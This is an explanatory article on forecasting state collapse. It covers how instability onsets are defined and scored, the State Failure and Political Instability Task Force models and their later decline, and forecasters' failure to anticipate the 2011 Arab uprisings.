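# Forecasting institutional collapse when rare shocks dominate outcomes

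## What these forecasts predict and how they are judged

Forecasting institutional collapse means estimating how likely an institution is to suddenly lose its ability to govern or function. Most of the work is about states. The best-known project dates from 1994, when researchers at the University of Maryland listed civil wars, mass killings and failed governments for the State Failure Task Force, a group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency and later renamed the Political Instability Task Force. Other teams forecast coups, deaths in battle, or riots in a single district. Forecasters hope that early warning could help governments prevent some of the damage, or at least prepare for it.

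The forecast is usually a probability, such as a 4% chance that a certain country will fall into civil war next year. A single outcome cannot show whether 4% was right, since both war and peace are compatible with it. Researchers therefore judge forecasts over thousands of cases, and the results depend a good deal on what they count as a collapse and which score they use.

### What counts as a collapse

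Some writers keep the word for the extreme case. Rotberg (2009), in *Disorder in the Ranks*, reserves "collapsed" for places with no government at all, such as Somalia, and uses "weak", "failing" and "failed" for states in lesser trouble. That leaves a forecaster with very few events to study. The Task Force casts a wider net. As Marshall, Gurr and Harff explain in *State Failure Problem Set* (2019), it counts four kinds of event:

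- Revolutionary wars, in which an organised group fights to overthrow the government, replace its leaders or seize a region. Each side must mobilise at least 1,000 people, and the fighting must kill at least 1,000 in total and more than 100 in at least one year.
- Ethnic wars, in which a national, ethnic or religious minority fights the government over its status. The same thresholds apply.
- Adverse regime changes. The main test is a fall of six points or more, within three years, on the Polity index, a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. Revolutions, contested break-ups of a state and the loss of central authority also qualify. Central authority is lost when a government can no longer effectively govern at least half of its territory and people.
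- Genocides and politicides, meaning sustained killing of an ethnic or religious group, or of political opponents, over six months or more.

A coup counts only if it changes the system of government enough, so a coup against an elected president will usually count, while one general ousting another may not. The Task Force excludes peaceful moves to democracy, including the fall of several communist governments in Eastern Europe. It also excludes the negotiated division of Czechoslovakia in 1993, but includes the break-ups of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia in 1991.

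Researchers disagree even about what counts as a civil war. Sambanis (2004), in *What Is Civil War?*, traced the differences between published lists to three questions: how many deaths make a war, when a war starts and ends, and how to tell a civil war from a colonial or international one. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, found scholars using the term both for conflicts with 25 battle deaths in a year and for the war in Syria, with more than 400,000 dead. Afghanistan has had one civil war since 1978 if unbroken fighting counts as a single war, and four if a new war begins whenever the government falls and its successor has to fight. In Colombia, a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year splits half a century of conflict into six separate episodes. These choices change findings. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl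 put their own list into an earlier study of power-sharing, the estimated effect of one type of agreement on the survival of democracy went from negative to positive.

The loss of central authority is the hardest event to date. GSDRC's *Posing the Problem of State Collapse*, a summary of an introductory essay, describes a long process of decay without clear turning points or warning signals. Coders use the rule about half the territory to date the event, but a government may approach that threshold over many years, so some of the suddenness in the data comes from the rule.

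### Country-years, onsets and base rates

Researchers divide this history into country-years, each covering one country for one year, and mark the onsets of instability. An onset is the first year of one of the Task Force's events, or of a run of events that overlap or follow each other within five years. Later years of the same crisis are not new onsets, and most researchers drop them because a country already at war is not at risk of starting one.

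The base rate is the number of onsets divided by the number of country-years at risk. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, counted 141 onsets in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, or 1.9%. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, counted 109 in 5,421 between 1976 and 2017, or 2.0%. Sambanis, using a different list that covered only civil wars, found 2.08%. The base rate is therefore about 2% a year. At that rate, a country has about an 18% chance of an onset within ten years, and if onsets were independent across 150 such countries, a year without any would occur only about once in twenty years.

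Two per cent is an average over very different places and times. A forecaster's base rate depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to calculate it. In the data of Goldstone and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa had 49 onsets, while North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia together had 32 from roughly the same number of country-years at risk. The world had 35 onsets in the decade from 1965 and only 17 in the nine years from 1995, when there were more countries. A narrower class is more like the case being forecast but contains fewer events. A forecaster who looked only at "oil-exporting monarchies with a ruler over 80" might find twelve country-years, and the base rate would be 0% or 8% depending on whether one of them had an onset. No formula picks the right class, so two careful forecasters can start from different base rates.

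### Hits, false alarms and precision

A hypothetical model sorts 1,000 country-years, 20 of which have an onset, into those that need a warning and those that do not.

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No warning | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of onsets that had a warning, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet country-years that had a warning, 196 out of 980, or 20%. Precision is the share of warnings followed by an onset, 16 out of 212, or 7.5%. Readers who take "80% accurate" to mean that four in five warnings come true are confusing the hit rate with precision.

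With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the onsets with a warning make up a share *h* × *b* of all cases, and the false alarms make up *f* × (1 − *b*). Hence:

precision = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is 2%, the false-alarm rate applies to 49 times as many cases as the hit rate does. In the example, raising the hit rate to 100% would lift precision only from 7.5% to about 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would lift it to 14%.

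Ulfelder (2011), who had served as the Task Force's research director, worked through a similar case in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*. Suppose civil war begins in five of 150 countries each year, and a model is 80% accurate at the threshold where it misclassifies the same share of onsets and quiet cases. The Task Force reported about this accuracy for its own model. The model would put 33 countries on its warning list. Four of them would go to war, and one war would break out elsewhere. Even at 95% accuracy, which Ulfelder did not expect to see in a lifetime, only five of the twelve countries on the list would go to war. A stricter threshold shortens the list but misses more wars.

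Whether such a list is worth having depends on costs. If a preventive mission costs $10 million and works half the time, and a collapse costs $1 billion, the mission pays for itself wherever the risk is above 2%, so a precision of 7.5% is high enough. If the government can afford only three missions a year, a list of 33 names is not much help. Ulfelder thought the warnings worthwhile for genocide, where delay does the most harm, and expected expert judgement to do worse.

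The base rate in a research sample can also be misleadingly high. Because onsets are scarce, many researchers fit models to all the onsets plus a few quiet cases for each. With three quiet cases per onset, the sample's base rate is 25%. If half of a model's high-risk group in such a sample suffers an onset, only about 6% of the cases it rates as high-risk would do so in the real world at a base rate of 2%.

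Plain accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were correct. The model in the table gets 800 out of 1,000 right. A model that always answers "no collapse" gets 980 right but has a hit rate of zero. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were right 96.6% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts still had skill, since they caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes with 100 warnings. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from the Australian weather-research centre CAWCR, gives the "false alarm ratio", the share of warnings that failed, as 72%. The similarly named false-alarm rate, the share of tornado-free occasions that had a warning, was under 3%.

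### Scores for probabilities

Warnings lose information because a country just over the threshold gets the same label as one far above it. Three measures use the probabilities or rankings directly.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if two countries that collapsed had forecasts of 30% and 10%, and three that did not had forecasts of 20%, 5% and 2%, the model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. If the sample included a thousand more countries that did not collapse, with the same spread of forecasts as those three, the AUROC would stay at 0.83 but precision would fall. For this reason, Baillie and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall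 curve, which summarises precision across all hit rates. Their one-year model scored 0.108, while a random ranking would score roughly the base rate, 0.02.

A forecast is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. Among all country-years given a 10% probability, for example, about one in ten should see an onset. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. Halving every probability in a calibrated forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the probabilities too low. A forecaster who gives every country a 2% probability is well calibrated if the overall onset rate is 2%, but does not distinguish Norway from Somalia.

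The Brier score covers both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, because it rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. For rare events, scores differ little between forecasts. At a base rate of 2%, always saying 0% scores 0.0200 and always saying 2% scores 0.0196. A well-calibrated model that found a group of 50 country-years, out of 1,000, containing half of all the onsets would be very useful, but it would score about 0.018, only 9% better than always saying 2%.

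### Few events, unequal events, linked events

Rare events make models harder to build as well as harder to score. A hundred or so onsets give a model little to learn from, and when Baillie and colleagues tried to model each type of instability separately, the models performed poorly. With enough variables, a model can fit chance features of a hundred cases and then fail on new ones. Baillie and colleagues suspected that earlier civil-war models with eight or ten predictors had this problem, so they limited their own to three and ran an out-of-sample test, on data they had not used to build the model. Adding onsets from further back in time introduces drift, a change in what causes the events.

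Collapses also differ enormously in size, but a table of onsets records each one as a 1. Suppose nine wars kill 1,000 people each and a tenth kills 91,000. A model that predicts only the nine smaller wars has a hit rate of 90% but misses 91% of the deaths. Data with this pattern have a heavy tail, which statisticians often describe with a power law. The Task Force's scale for deaths in genocides gives some idea of the spread. Each half-point on it represents a doubling, from 1,000 deaths a year up to 256,000.

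One collapse can cause another. About half of the 141 episodes in Goldstone and colleagues combined several types of instability that overlapped or followed in close succession, and only one politicide occurred in isolation. Merging these into one episode accounts for links within a country, but not for links between countries, where a war in a neighboring country raises the risk. Nor does it account for cascades, in which each person, unit or country that gives way makes the next more likely to do so, as when each protester in the street makes it safer for another to join. If 100 countries had no onsets for four years and ten in the fifth, the base rate would be 2% a year, the same as if two countries had fallen every year, but a government that had planned for two a year would be overwhelmed. If the ten onsets share a cause, a researcher may also learn little more from them than from one.

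### Conditions and triggers, where and when

Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, separates a country's underlying instability from the events that set off a crisis. The underlying conditions, such as a weak state, a divided elite or a poor population, change slowly, while triggers such as a rigged election, an assassination, a mass demonstration or violence across the border happen quickly. Very stable countries survive almost any trigger and very unstable ones succumb to almost any, so a model based on conditions predicts well for both groups. It predicts poorly for countries in between, where the outcome depends on whether a large enough shock arrives.

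Even a forecaster who knows a country's conditions perfectly may have to give collapse a low probability until a shock occurs. Suppose every country has a 10% chance each year of a shock such as a disputed election, which brings down the government half the time in a fragile state and 1% of the time in a solid one. The forecaster should then give the fragile state a 5% chance of collapse that year and the solid one 0.1%. This fiftyfold difference is useful, but the forecast for the fragile state should not rise above 5% until the shock begins, and by then there may be only days left to act.

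Conditions mostly help a forecaster predict where a collapse will occur, while triggers help predict when. Ordinary scores don't separate these two skills. Suppose that over ten years, two fragile countries each suffer one onset and eight solid countries suffer none. A model that gives the fragile countries the same high risk every year, and the solid ones the same low risk, cannot predict timing, but its AUROC is still 0.91, counting ties as half.

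In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) used unusually rich local data from Colombia and Indonesia to test separately whether models could predict where violence would occur and when it would increase. Their machine-learning models used hundreds of variables about each district to predict the next year's violence. The models were good at identifying hot spots, places with five or more incidents in a year, but poor at predicting which places would become more violent than their own average. The most useful predictors barely changed from year to year, among them rugged terrain in Colombia and religious and ethnic diversity in Indonesia. Adding elections, natural disasters, weather and commodity prices helped little.

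When Blattman and colleagues trained on some districts and predicted others across the same years, though, the shocks did typically help. They took this as a sign that the records were too short. In their view, a model cannot learn the effect of a kind of shock that is missing from its training data, so longer records should slowly improve predictions of when conflict breaks out. They also acknowledged that conflict may break out for largely idiosyncratic reasons, in which case more data of the same sort would not help much.

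## The CIA-funded model of state failure

The State Failure Task Force began in 1994 at the request of US Vice President Al Gore, and the academics who led it worked as consultants to the CIA. Their early models relied mainly on regime type, infant mortality and openness to trade. Two political scientists, King and Zeng (2001), published the first independent evaluation of this work, *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*. They called the Task Force's data the best in existence on the subject, but found that its forecast probabilities were too high and that it had exaggerated its performance. The group, renamed the Political Instability Task Force, published a simpler model in 2010. That model did very well in the group's own test on 1995 to 2004, but poorly in the following decade.

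### Probabilities from a lopsided sample

The Task Force fitted its models to every onset of state failure but only a small sample of country-years without one. This is a case-control design, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. It can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data, according to *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), a companion paper to the evaluation.

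Because such a sample contains far too many failures, researchers must correct the probabilities that come out of it. The correction is easiest to see in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose a sample includes every onset but only one in 17 of the quiet country-years. The odds of an onset in any group of countries will then look 17 times higher than they are. In general, if *s* is the share of onsets in the sample and *b* is the real base rate:

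real odds = sample odds × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

The Task Force had left this step out. King (2005), in *State Failure*, gave two examples. The Task Force reported a probability of 0.72 that Brazil would fail, but its model, correctly interpreted, implied 0.11. For Somalia it reported 0.45, but the model implied 0.04. In both cases the corrected odds are about a twentieth of the published odds, as expected if the same correction applies to every country.

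Dividing every country's odds by the same number doesn't change their order, so Brazil still ranks above Somalia. The uncorrected forecasts could therefore have been a decent guide to which countries were most at risk, but they were no use for deciding whether any risk was high enough to act on. King and Zeng also argued that the Task Force's errors had biased, in unpredictable directions, its conclusions about what causes states to fail. They reanalysed the data with other methods, including neural networks, and reported significantly better forecasts than the corrected models gave.

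### How the 2010 model works

Goldstone and colleagues, who built the 2010 model for the Task Force, kept the case-control design. They proceeded as follows:

1. They started with the 141 onsets between 1955 and 2003 and dropped 24 for which they had no reliable data from two years earlier, mostly in newly independent countries. That left 117.
2. For each onset they picked three quiet countries at random from the same region and year. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, they chose among African countries that had been stable from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four countries as they were in 1967.
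3. They searched for the variables that best separated the 117 onsets from the 351 controls, and dropped any variable that did not noticeably improve accuracy.
4. They repeated the exercise with two more random sets of controls, to check that the result did not depend on the draw.

Matching controls by region and year stops the model from simply learning that Africa in the 1990s was more dangerous than Western Europe. Because every control had to be stable for seven years, the sample left out countries that had just recovered from a crisis or were about to enter one, which are presumably among the hardest cases to classify.

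After the search, four variables remained in the model: the type of regime, infant mortality relative to the world average for that year, whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts, and whether the state severely discriminates against a minority. Using relative infant mortality prevents the worldwide fall in infant deaths from making every country look safer over time.

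The regime variable contributes most of the model's predictive power. It combines Polity's measures of how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how competitive its politics are.

| Regime type | Description | Odds of an onset, relative to full autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | No real contest for the top office, and repressed political participation, as in North Korea or Saudi Arabia | 1 |
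| Partial autocracy | Competitive elections with tightly controlled participation, or substantial participation without a real contest for the top office, as in Jordan | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections for the top office, but flaws in the elections or in participation | 6.2 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | The same, plus polarised, winner-take-all competition between blocs, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup | 36.9 |
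| Full democracy | Free and fair elections with open, well-established participation, as in Costa Rica | 2.7 (not significantly different from 1) |

A country's score is the product of the ratios for its risk factors, or 1 if it has none. The chance that a particular country was the one in its group of four to suffer the onset is its score divided by the sum of all four scores. If a factional partial democracy is grouped with three full autocracies that are otherwise identical to it, its chance is 36.9 / 39.9, or 92%. This figure assumes that one of the four had an onset, so it is not the country's actual risk. If a full autocracy's actual risk were 0.3% a year, an otherwise identical factional partial democracy's risk would be about 10%.

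The other ratios are 22 for countries with four neighbours at war, 6.6 for a country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality worldwide compared with one at the 25th, and 1.9 for discrimination. Some of the estimates are very uncertain. Only 11 onsets occurred in countries with four neighbours at war, and the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 3.4 to 142. The interval for factional partial democracies runs from 13.5 to 101.

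Part of the regime effect may come from the definitions. The most common kind of adverse regime change is a fall of six points on the Polity scale, and a full autocracy is already too near the bottom to fall that far. It can still have a revolution or lose control of its territory. This probably helps explain why the ratio for factional partial democracies is 157 for regime changes and only 28.5 for civil wars, though 28.5 is still a very large effect.

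The political scientist James Vreeland raised a different objection, that Polity's coders considered low-level violence when deciding whether a country was factional. A model that uses their judgement to predict civil war would then be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of protest and civil violence to the model, and the regime effects barely changed. This is a good answer to the objection as Vreeland put it, but it doesn't rule out hindsight, because someone who codes the politics of the 1970s decades later may know which countries collapsed.

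Once these four variables were in the model, many factors that other scholars had linked to civil war added nothing, including ethnic diversity, oil exports, inequality and inflation. The team also ran James Fearon and David Laitin's rival model of civil war on the same data. It classified 71% of onsets correctly, compared with 82% for the Task Force's model. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the simple regression, although King and Zeng's results might have suggested they would.

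Accuracy also changed little with lead time. It was slightly higher with data from one year before the onset and fell only to 75% with data from four years before. This suggests that the model measures slow-moving conditions, and so is better at predicting where an onset is likely than when it will happen.

### The 1995–2004 test

Performance on a matched sample says little about how useful a model would be in practice, so Goldstone and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994. The analyst would fit it to data up to that year, rank all countries by their risk for 1995 using their 1993 characteristics, then add the data for 1995 and do the same for 1996, and so on. The test covered every country with more than 500,000 people, apart from those less than two years old or already in crisis. There were 21 onsets in 1,246 country-years, a base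 rate of 1.7%. If a place in the top fifth of the risk ranking counts as a warning, the results were:

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth (warning) | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| The rest (no warning) | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The paper reports that the model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets (86%) and gave no warning in 81% of the quiet country-years. It does not report the precision, which was 18 out of 251 warnings, or 7%. An analyst using the model would have had a list of about 25 countries each year, fewer than two of which would have had an onset.

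That is still about four times better than picking countries at random. The model was more impressive at ruling countries out. Only three onsets occurred in the 995 country-years without a warning (0.3%), so it would have helped a government decide which countries it could safely ignore.

The test was not completely out-of-sample, however. The imaginary analyst used only past data to estimate the size of each variable's effect, but the researchers had used data up to 2003 to choose the variables and devise the five regime types. Of the 21 onsets in the test, 17 were already in those data. The team found the other four when it updated its list. Three of them were in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to be conclusive.

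### Why 87% was really about 11%

In the paper's matched sample of 468 country-years, 87% of those in the top tenth by estimated risk had an onset two years later. Onsets are much more common in this sample than in the world as a whole, so the figure does not mean that a country in the riskiest tenth of the world is almost certain to collapse.

But a quarter of the country-years in this sample were onsets, compared with 1.9% in the world. The top tenth of the sample is about 47 country-years, of which about 41 were onsets and six were controls. At the real base rate, each control stands for about 17 quiet country-years, so the six controls represent about 103. The onset rate is then 41 out of 144, or about 28%. The same correction shrinks the other figures too:

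| Tenth of the sample, by estimated risk | Onset rate in the sample | Approximate rate at a 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 87% | 28% |
| Second | 61% | 8% |
| Third | 44% | 4% |
| Fourth | 26% | 2% |
| Fifth to seventh | 7–11% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Eighth | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Ninth and tenth | 0% | 0% |

The fourth tenth appears to be at high risk in the sample, but its corrected risk is about that of an average country. These figures are approximate because the controls came from the same regions and years as the onsets, and so are not typical of country-years without an onset.

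In the 1995–2004 test, the top tenth of countries had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%. The rate for the top tenth of the sample was higher, at 28%, largely because that group represents fewer countries. It contains about a third of the onsets and fewer than 2% of the controls. That corresponds to only about 2% of real country-years, or roughly three countries a year, compared with about 12 a year in the test. The smaller group also misses more onsets.

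Another result in the same paper supports the lower figure. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. A constant risk of 11% a year would give shares of 45% and 70%. At 87% a year, almost all of these countries would have an onset within two years.

The researchers knew about the sampling problem. They cited King and Zeng, adjusted their coefficients to the real frequency of onsets before ranking countries, and warned in a footnote that the scores from the matched sample were not estimates of risk. They still presented the 87% without converting it to reflect the real frequency of onsets.

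### What happened after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model again over a longer period. The top fifth of the risk ranking contained 85.7% of onsets in 1995–2004, the same as in the original paper, but 35.3% in 2005–2014. A random fifth of countries would contain 20% on average, so the model was still better than chance.

The small number of onsets alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The smallest counts that give 35.3% are six onsets out of 17. Even with only 17 onsets, a drop this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times if the model had been equally good in both decades.

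The decline remained when Bowlsby and colleagues left out the Arab cases, which seemed a likely cause because the uprisings of 2011 struck autocracies, the type of regime that the model rated safest.

The original test may also have overstated the model's accuracy. Its variables had been chosen partly with the test decade in view, and Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model's predictive power peaked in that decade. The mix of events also helped, because in the matched samples the model classified about 88% of regime changes correctly but only about 80% of civil wars. Nine of the 21 onsets in the test (43%) were regime changes without a war or genocide, compared with 31% of all onsets since 1955. So one might have expected a somewhat lower hit rate in the next decade even if the world had not changed, though hardly a fall to 35%.

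Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the model suffered from drift, meaning that the causes of instability change over time. Its predictive power had varied substantially over the whole period, including the years its builders used to choose the variables. Overfitting would explain poor results on new data, but not why the same four variables worked much better in some of the old decades than in others. They also found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and a model of armed conflict, which makes it harder to blame one team's choices. Drift seems to be the main explanation for the decline, and the favourable test seems to have exaggerated it.

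The abstract does not identify the mechanism, but there is a plausible one. The end of the Cold War produced many new, weak electoral governments, which for some years may have been the most likely places for a coup or a war. As some became stable democracies and others became autocracies, fewer countries would have been left in the category the model rated as highest risk, and the next crises would have occurred in countries outside it.

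The usual remedy is to refit the model often and give less weight to old data, but this quickly becomes impractical for rare events. At about three onsets a year, the last ten years provide about 30 examples, from which the researcher must estimate seven coefficients for the four variables (four of the seven are for regime type) and any regional differences. Using more years gives steadier estimates, but the relationships they describe may no longer hold. Refitting also adjusts only the weights on variables already in the model, so it would not help if the next crises had a cause that none of them measured.

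The decline also weakens Goldstone and colleagues' causal argument that scholars should pay more attention to political institutions and less to economics because institutions predicted instability best. Bowlsby and colleagues warned against treating predictive success as evidence for a theory. If the best predictor in one decade is mediocre in the next, its earlier success may reflect the conditions of that decade more than the causes of state failure.

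### Whether imprecise warnings are worth having

Ulfelder, who helped build the model, had defended such forecasts in 2011, before anyone had documented the decline. He argued that false alarms are unavoidable with events this rare, as they are in tests for rare diseases and in polygraph screening, so the forecasts should be compared with a government's alternatives. One was to rely on experts, but Philip Tetlock's research had shown that their judgement of international politics was unreliable. The other was to wait for crises and respond to them, which makes sense if prevention is expensive or ineffective, or if little is lost by responding late.

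Forecasts can also help a government that doesn't intend to intervene. Officials may know that a mass killing is possible in some country and still have no plan for it, because they don't expect it soon. They might prepare one if a model with a good record ranked the country as high risk.

This argument holds up well for the 7% precision in the original test, but it depends on the model continuing to find most onsets. With a hit rate of 35%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a base rate of 2%, precision falls to about 3.5%, less than twice that of random picks. The absence of a warning is also much less reassuring if most onsets occur in countries that didn't get one.

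Ulfelder suggested several ways to improve forecasts of genocide. One was to widen the definition to cover mass killing in general, since the narrower definition left only a few dozen cases in half a century. Another was to forecast smaller atrocities, such as the first time more than 100 civilians are killed in a year, which would also provide more cases and possibly earlier warnings. He also advised researchers to choose models by their performance on data held out from the fitting. This guards against overfitting, but if the held-out cases come from the same decades as the rest, it cannot show whether the patterns change over time.

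### The United States, and the end of the public record

The Task Force's charter prohibited it from making forecasts about the United States. King brought this up in September 2005, when Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans and a third of the city's police were not reporting for work. He thought the breakdown met the Task Force's definition of state failure, and doubted that either its model or his could have predicted it. But one city would not have counted under the coding rule that requires a government to lose control of half its territory or people.

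Members could still apply the criteria themselves. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who joined in 2017, said in *Book Talk* (Walter 2022) that she noticed the Task Force's risk factors appearing in the United States while she was studying other countries. She named two: a system of government between democracy and autocracy, often called an anocracy, and leaders who mobilise people along ethnic or religious lines. The Independent reported that she told CNN the United States was close to "high risk" of civil war, the level at which the Task Force would put a country on its watch list. "Anocracy" is a broader category than the one in the 2010 model, whose builders had rejected the term because it lumped together very different regimes.

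The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity data, applied the model more directly. In 2016 it began to code political competition in the United States as factional, which in its view put the country at high risk under the Task Force's model. The US Polity score fell to +5 at the end of 2020, just below the threshold for democracy, and recovered to +8 in 2021. The Center then coded a "presidential coup" on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and lowered the score to 0. A fall of eight points is large enough to count as an adverse regime change, so on this coding the warning came true after nine years. But both the warning and the event depend on the Center's own judgement, so someone who disagrees with its coding has reason to doubt both.

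The Task Force's public work has dwindled. According to George Mason University's *Political Instability Task Force* page, the university housed the data and analysis until 2012, the year Goldstone left. The US government, through the Task Force, paid for the Polity data until 29 February 2020, stopping after the political scientist Michael D. Ward, a consultant to the Task Force, had developed an algorithm to code the scores. The Center says this created a dilemma, since new scores from its own coders would be used to check the algorithm's output, and it has withheld updates until it finds other funding. Parus Analytics' *Political Instability Task Force Worldwide Atrocities Dataset*, a CIA-funded record of killings of civilians, also stops in February 2020.

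The group seems to have outlasted these projects for a time. Walter still spoke of sitting on it in January 2022, but by November 2023 *All democracies are fragile* (Zomorodi, Faulkner White and Meshkinpour, 2023) described her as having "previously served". No one appears to have publicly announced that it closed. The list of state failures hosted by the Center for Systemic Peace ends in 2018, so anyone testing the 2010 model on more recent years will have to code the onsets themselves.

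## The Arab uprisings of 2011

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohammed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. Within a month protesters had driven out Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, and on 11 February 2011 protests forced Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to resign. By the end of the year Libyan rebels had killed Muammar Qaddafi, Yemen's president had agreed to step down, Bahrain's monarchy had put down a mass protest movement, and Syria was sliding into civil war. Hardly anyone had forecast this, either from knowledge of the region or with statistical models.

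### What the specialists got wrong

The revolts surprised most academic specialists on the Arab world as much as everyone else, according to *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (Gause, 2011). Gause, a political scientist, had argued in 2005 that the United States should not encourage democracy there, partly because he considered its authoritarian allies stable. Specialists knew that the regimes were unpopular and in economic trouble. But they focused on explaining why these regimes had lasted while dictatorships fell in Latin America and eastern Europe, and this led some of them to underestimate the pressure for change.

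At the end of 2010, Qaddafi had ruled Libya for 41 years, the Assad family Syria for 40, Ali Abdullah Saleh Yemen for 32, Mubarak Egypt for 29 and Ben Ali Tunisia for 23. These 165 years without a fall suggest that each regime's risk of falling was below about 1.8% a year (at 95% confidence). The true risk was probably higher, since the list contains only survivors. If each of the five had a 1.8% chance of falling in 2011, independently of the others, three or more would fall in the same year about once in 18,000 years. Three of them fell in 2011. A forecaster could reasonably have given each ruler a low probability of falling, but could not reasonably have treated the five risks as independent.

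Specialists had also assumed that Arab armies would never break with their rulers, many of whom were former officers. In 2011 the Egyptian and Tunisian armies, which were fairly professional and came from the same Sunni majority as most of the protesters, sided with the protesters. The Libyan and Yemeni armies split, while Bahrain's Sunni-led forces defended a Sunni monarchy against a mostly Shia population. Gause suggested that officers from a ruling minority would fight for the regime because they would lose their positions if it fell. He saw Syria as the test of this idea, and thought Bashar al-Assad would probably survive if the minority officers stayed loyal. Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

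Economic data gave little warning of the revolts, and many of the region's indicators looked favourable just beforehand, according to the Economic Research Forum's *Why economists missed the Arab Spring* (2018). Egypt and Tunisia were growing at a decent rate, and the International Monetary Fund was still praising them in 2010. Gause recounts that some specialists expected market reforms to win these regimes new supporters. But privatisation enriched a small circle that included the presidents' relatives, and the upper middle class did not come out to defend the regimes. Specialists were more accurate in expecting oil wealth to help keep regimes stable, as Libya was the only major exporter to face a serious challenge.

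A 2008 article in *Foreign Policy*, quoted in *Life Begins After 25* (2012) from the US think tank FPRI, used the age of populations to forecast that one or perhaps two of a group of countries including Tunisia, Libya and Egypt would be stable liberal democracies by 2020. The forecast was fairly accurate, since Tunisia was a democracy in 2020, although its president suspended parliament the next year. But because it covered twelve years, no one could have used it to predict a revolution in January 2011 or a war in Libya.

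### Forecasts to 2050, scored after nine years

*Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013), a statistical forecast from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), classified countries as having no armed conflict, a minor conflict or a major one with more than 1,000 deaths in a year. It used data for 1970–2009 to estimate how likely a country was to move between these states, given its population, infant mortality, education, age structure, oil, ethnic divisions and neighbours. It then simulated the future one year at a time, so that a war in one simulated year raised the risk of war in the same country and its neighbours in later years.

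The team expected the share of countries with an internal armed conflict to fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050, with a particularly strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa.

Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, compared the forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018. They judged the forecasts reasonably accurate overall, but found that the model had missed some important regional shifts. Their newspaper article, *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021), gives the main figures. The table compares these figures with the results of the original test, in which a model fitted to data from 1970–2000 forecast conflict in 2007–2009 (PRIO, *Conflict Prediction*).

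| A forecast counts as a warning above | Original test, 2007–2009 | Real forecasts, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hit rate 63%, false-alarm rate 3.0% | Hit rate 30%, false-alarm rate 0.6% |
| 30% | Hit rate 79%, false-alarm rate 8.5% | Hit rate nearly 70%, false-alarm rate 3.5% |

At each threshold, hits and false alarms were both lower in the real forecasts than in the test forecasts. At 30%, the real forecasts did about as well as the test forecasts had at 50%. This suggests that the model still ranked countries about as well as before but gave probabilities that were too low, as one would expect if it forecast a decline in war that did not happen.

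The hit rates look much better than the Task Force's because the target is easier. The PRIO team forecast whether a country would be at war in a given year, counting wars that had already begun, so the base rate was about 15% instead of 2%. At that base rate, about three in four warnings at the 30% threshold would be correct. Including ongoing wars is also a large part of why the AUROC in the original test was as high as 0.937, because a country at war this year is quite likely to be at war next year.

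The model gave high probabilities to most countries that had conflicts and correctly forecast a new one in Burkina Faso, but it was worse at predicting when wars would start. It missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011. Nygård and colleagues counted almost 700,000 people killed directly by war since 2010. Syria may account for more than half of them, although sources differ in how they count the dead. The team did not use political upheaval as a predictor and had no way to revise the forecasts once the fighting started.

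### Models of unarmed uprisings

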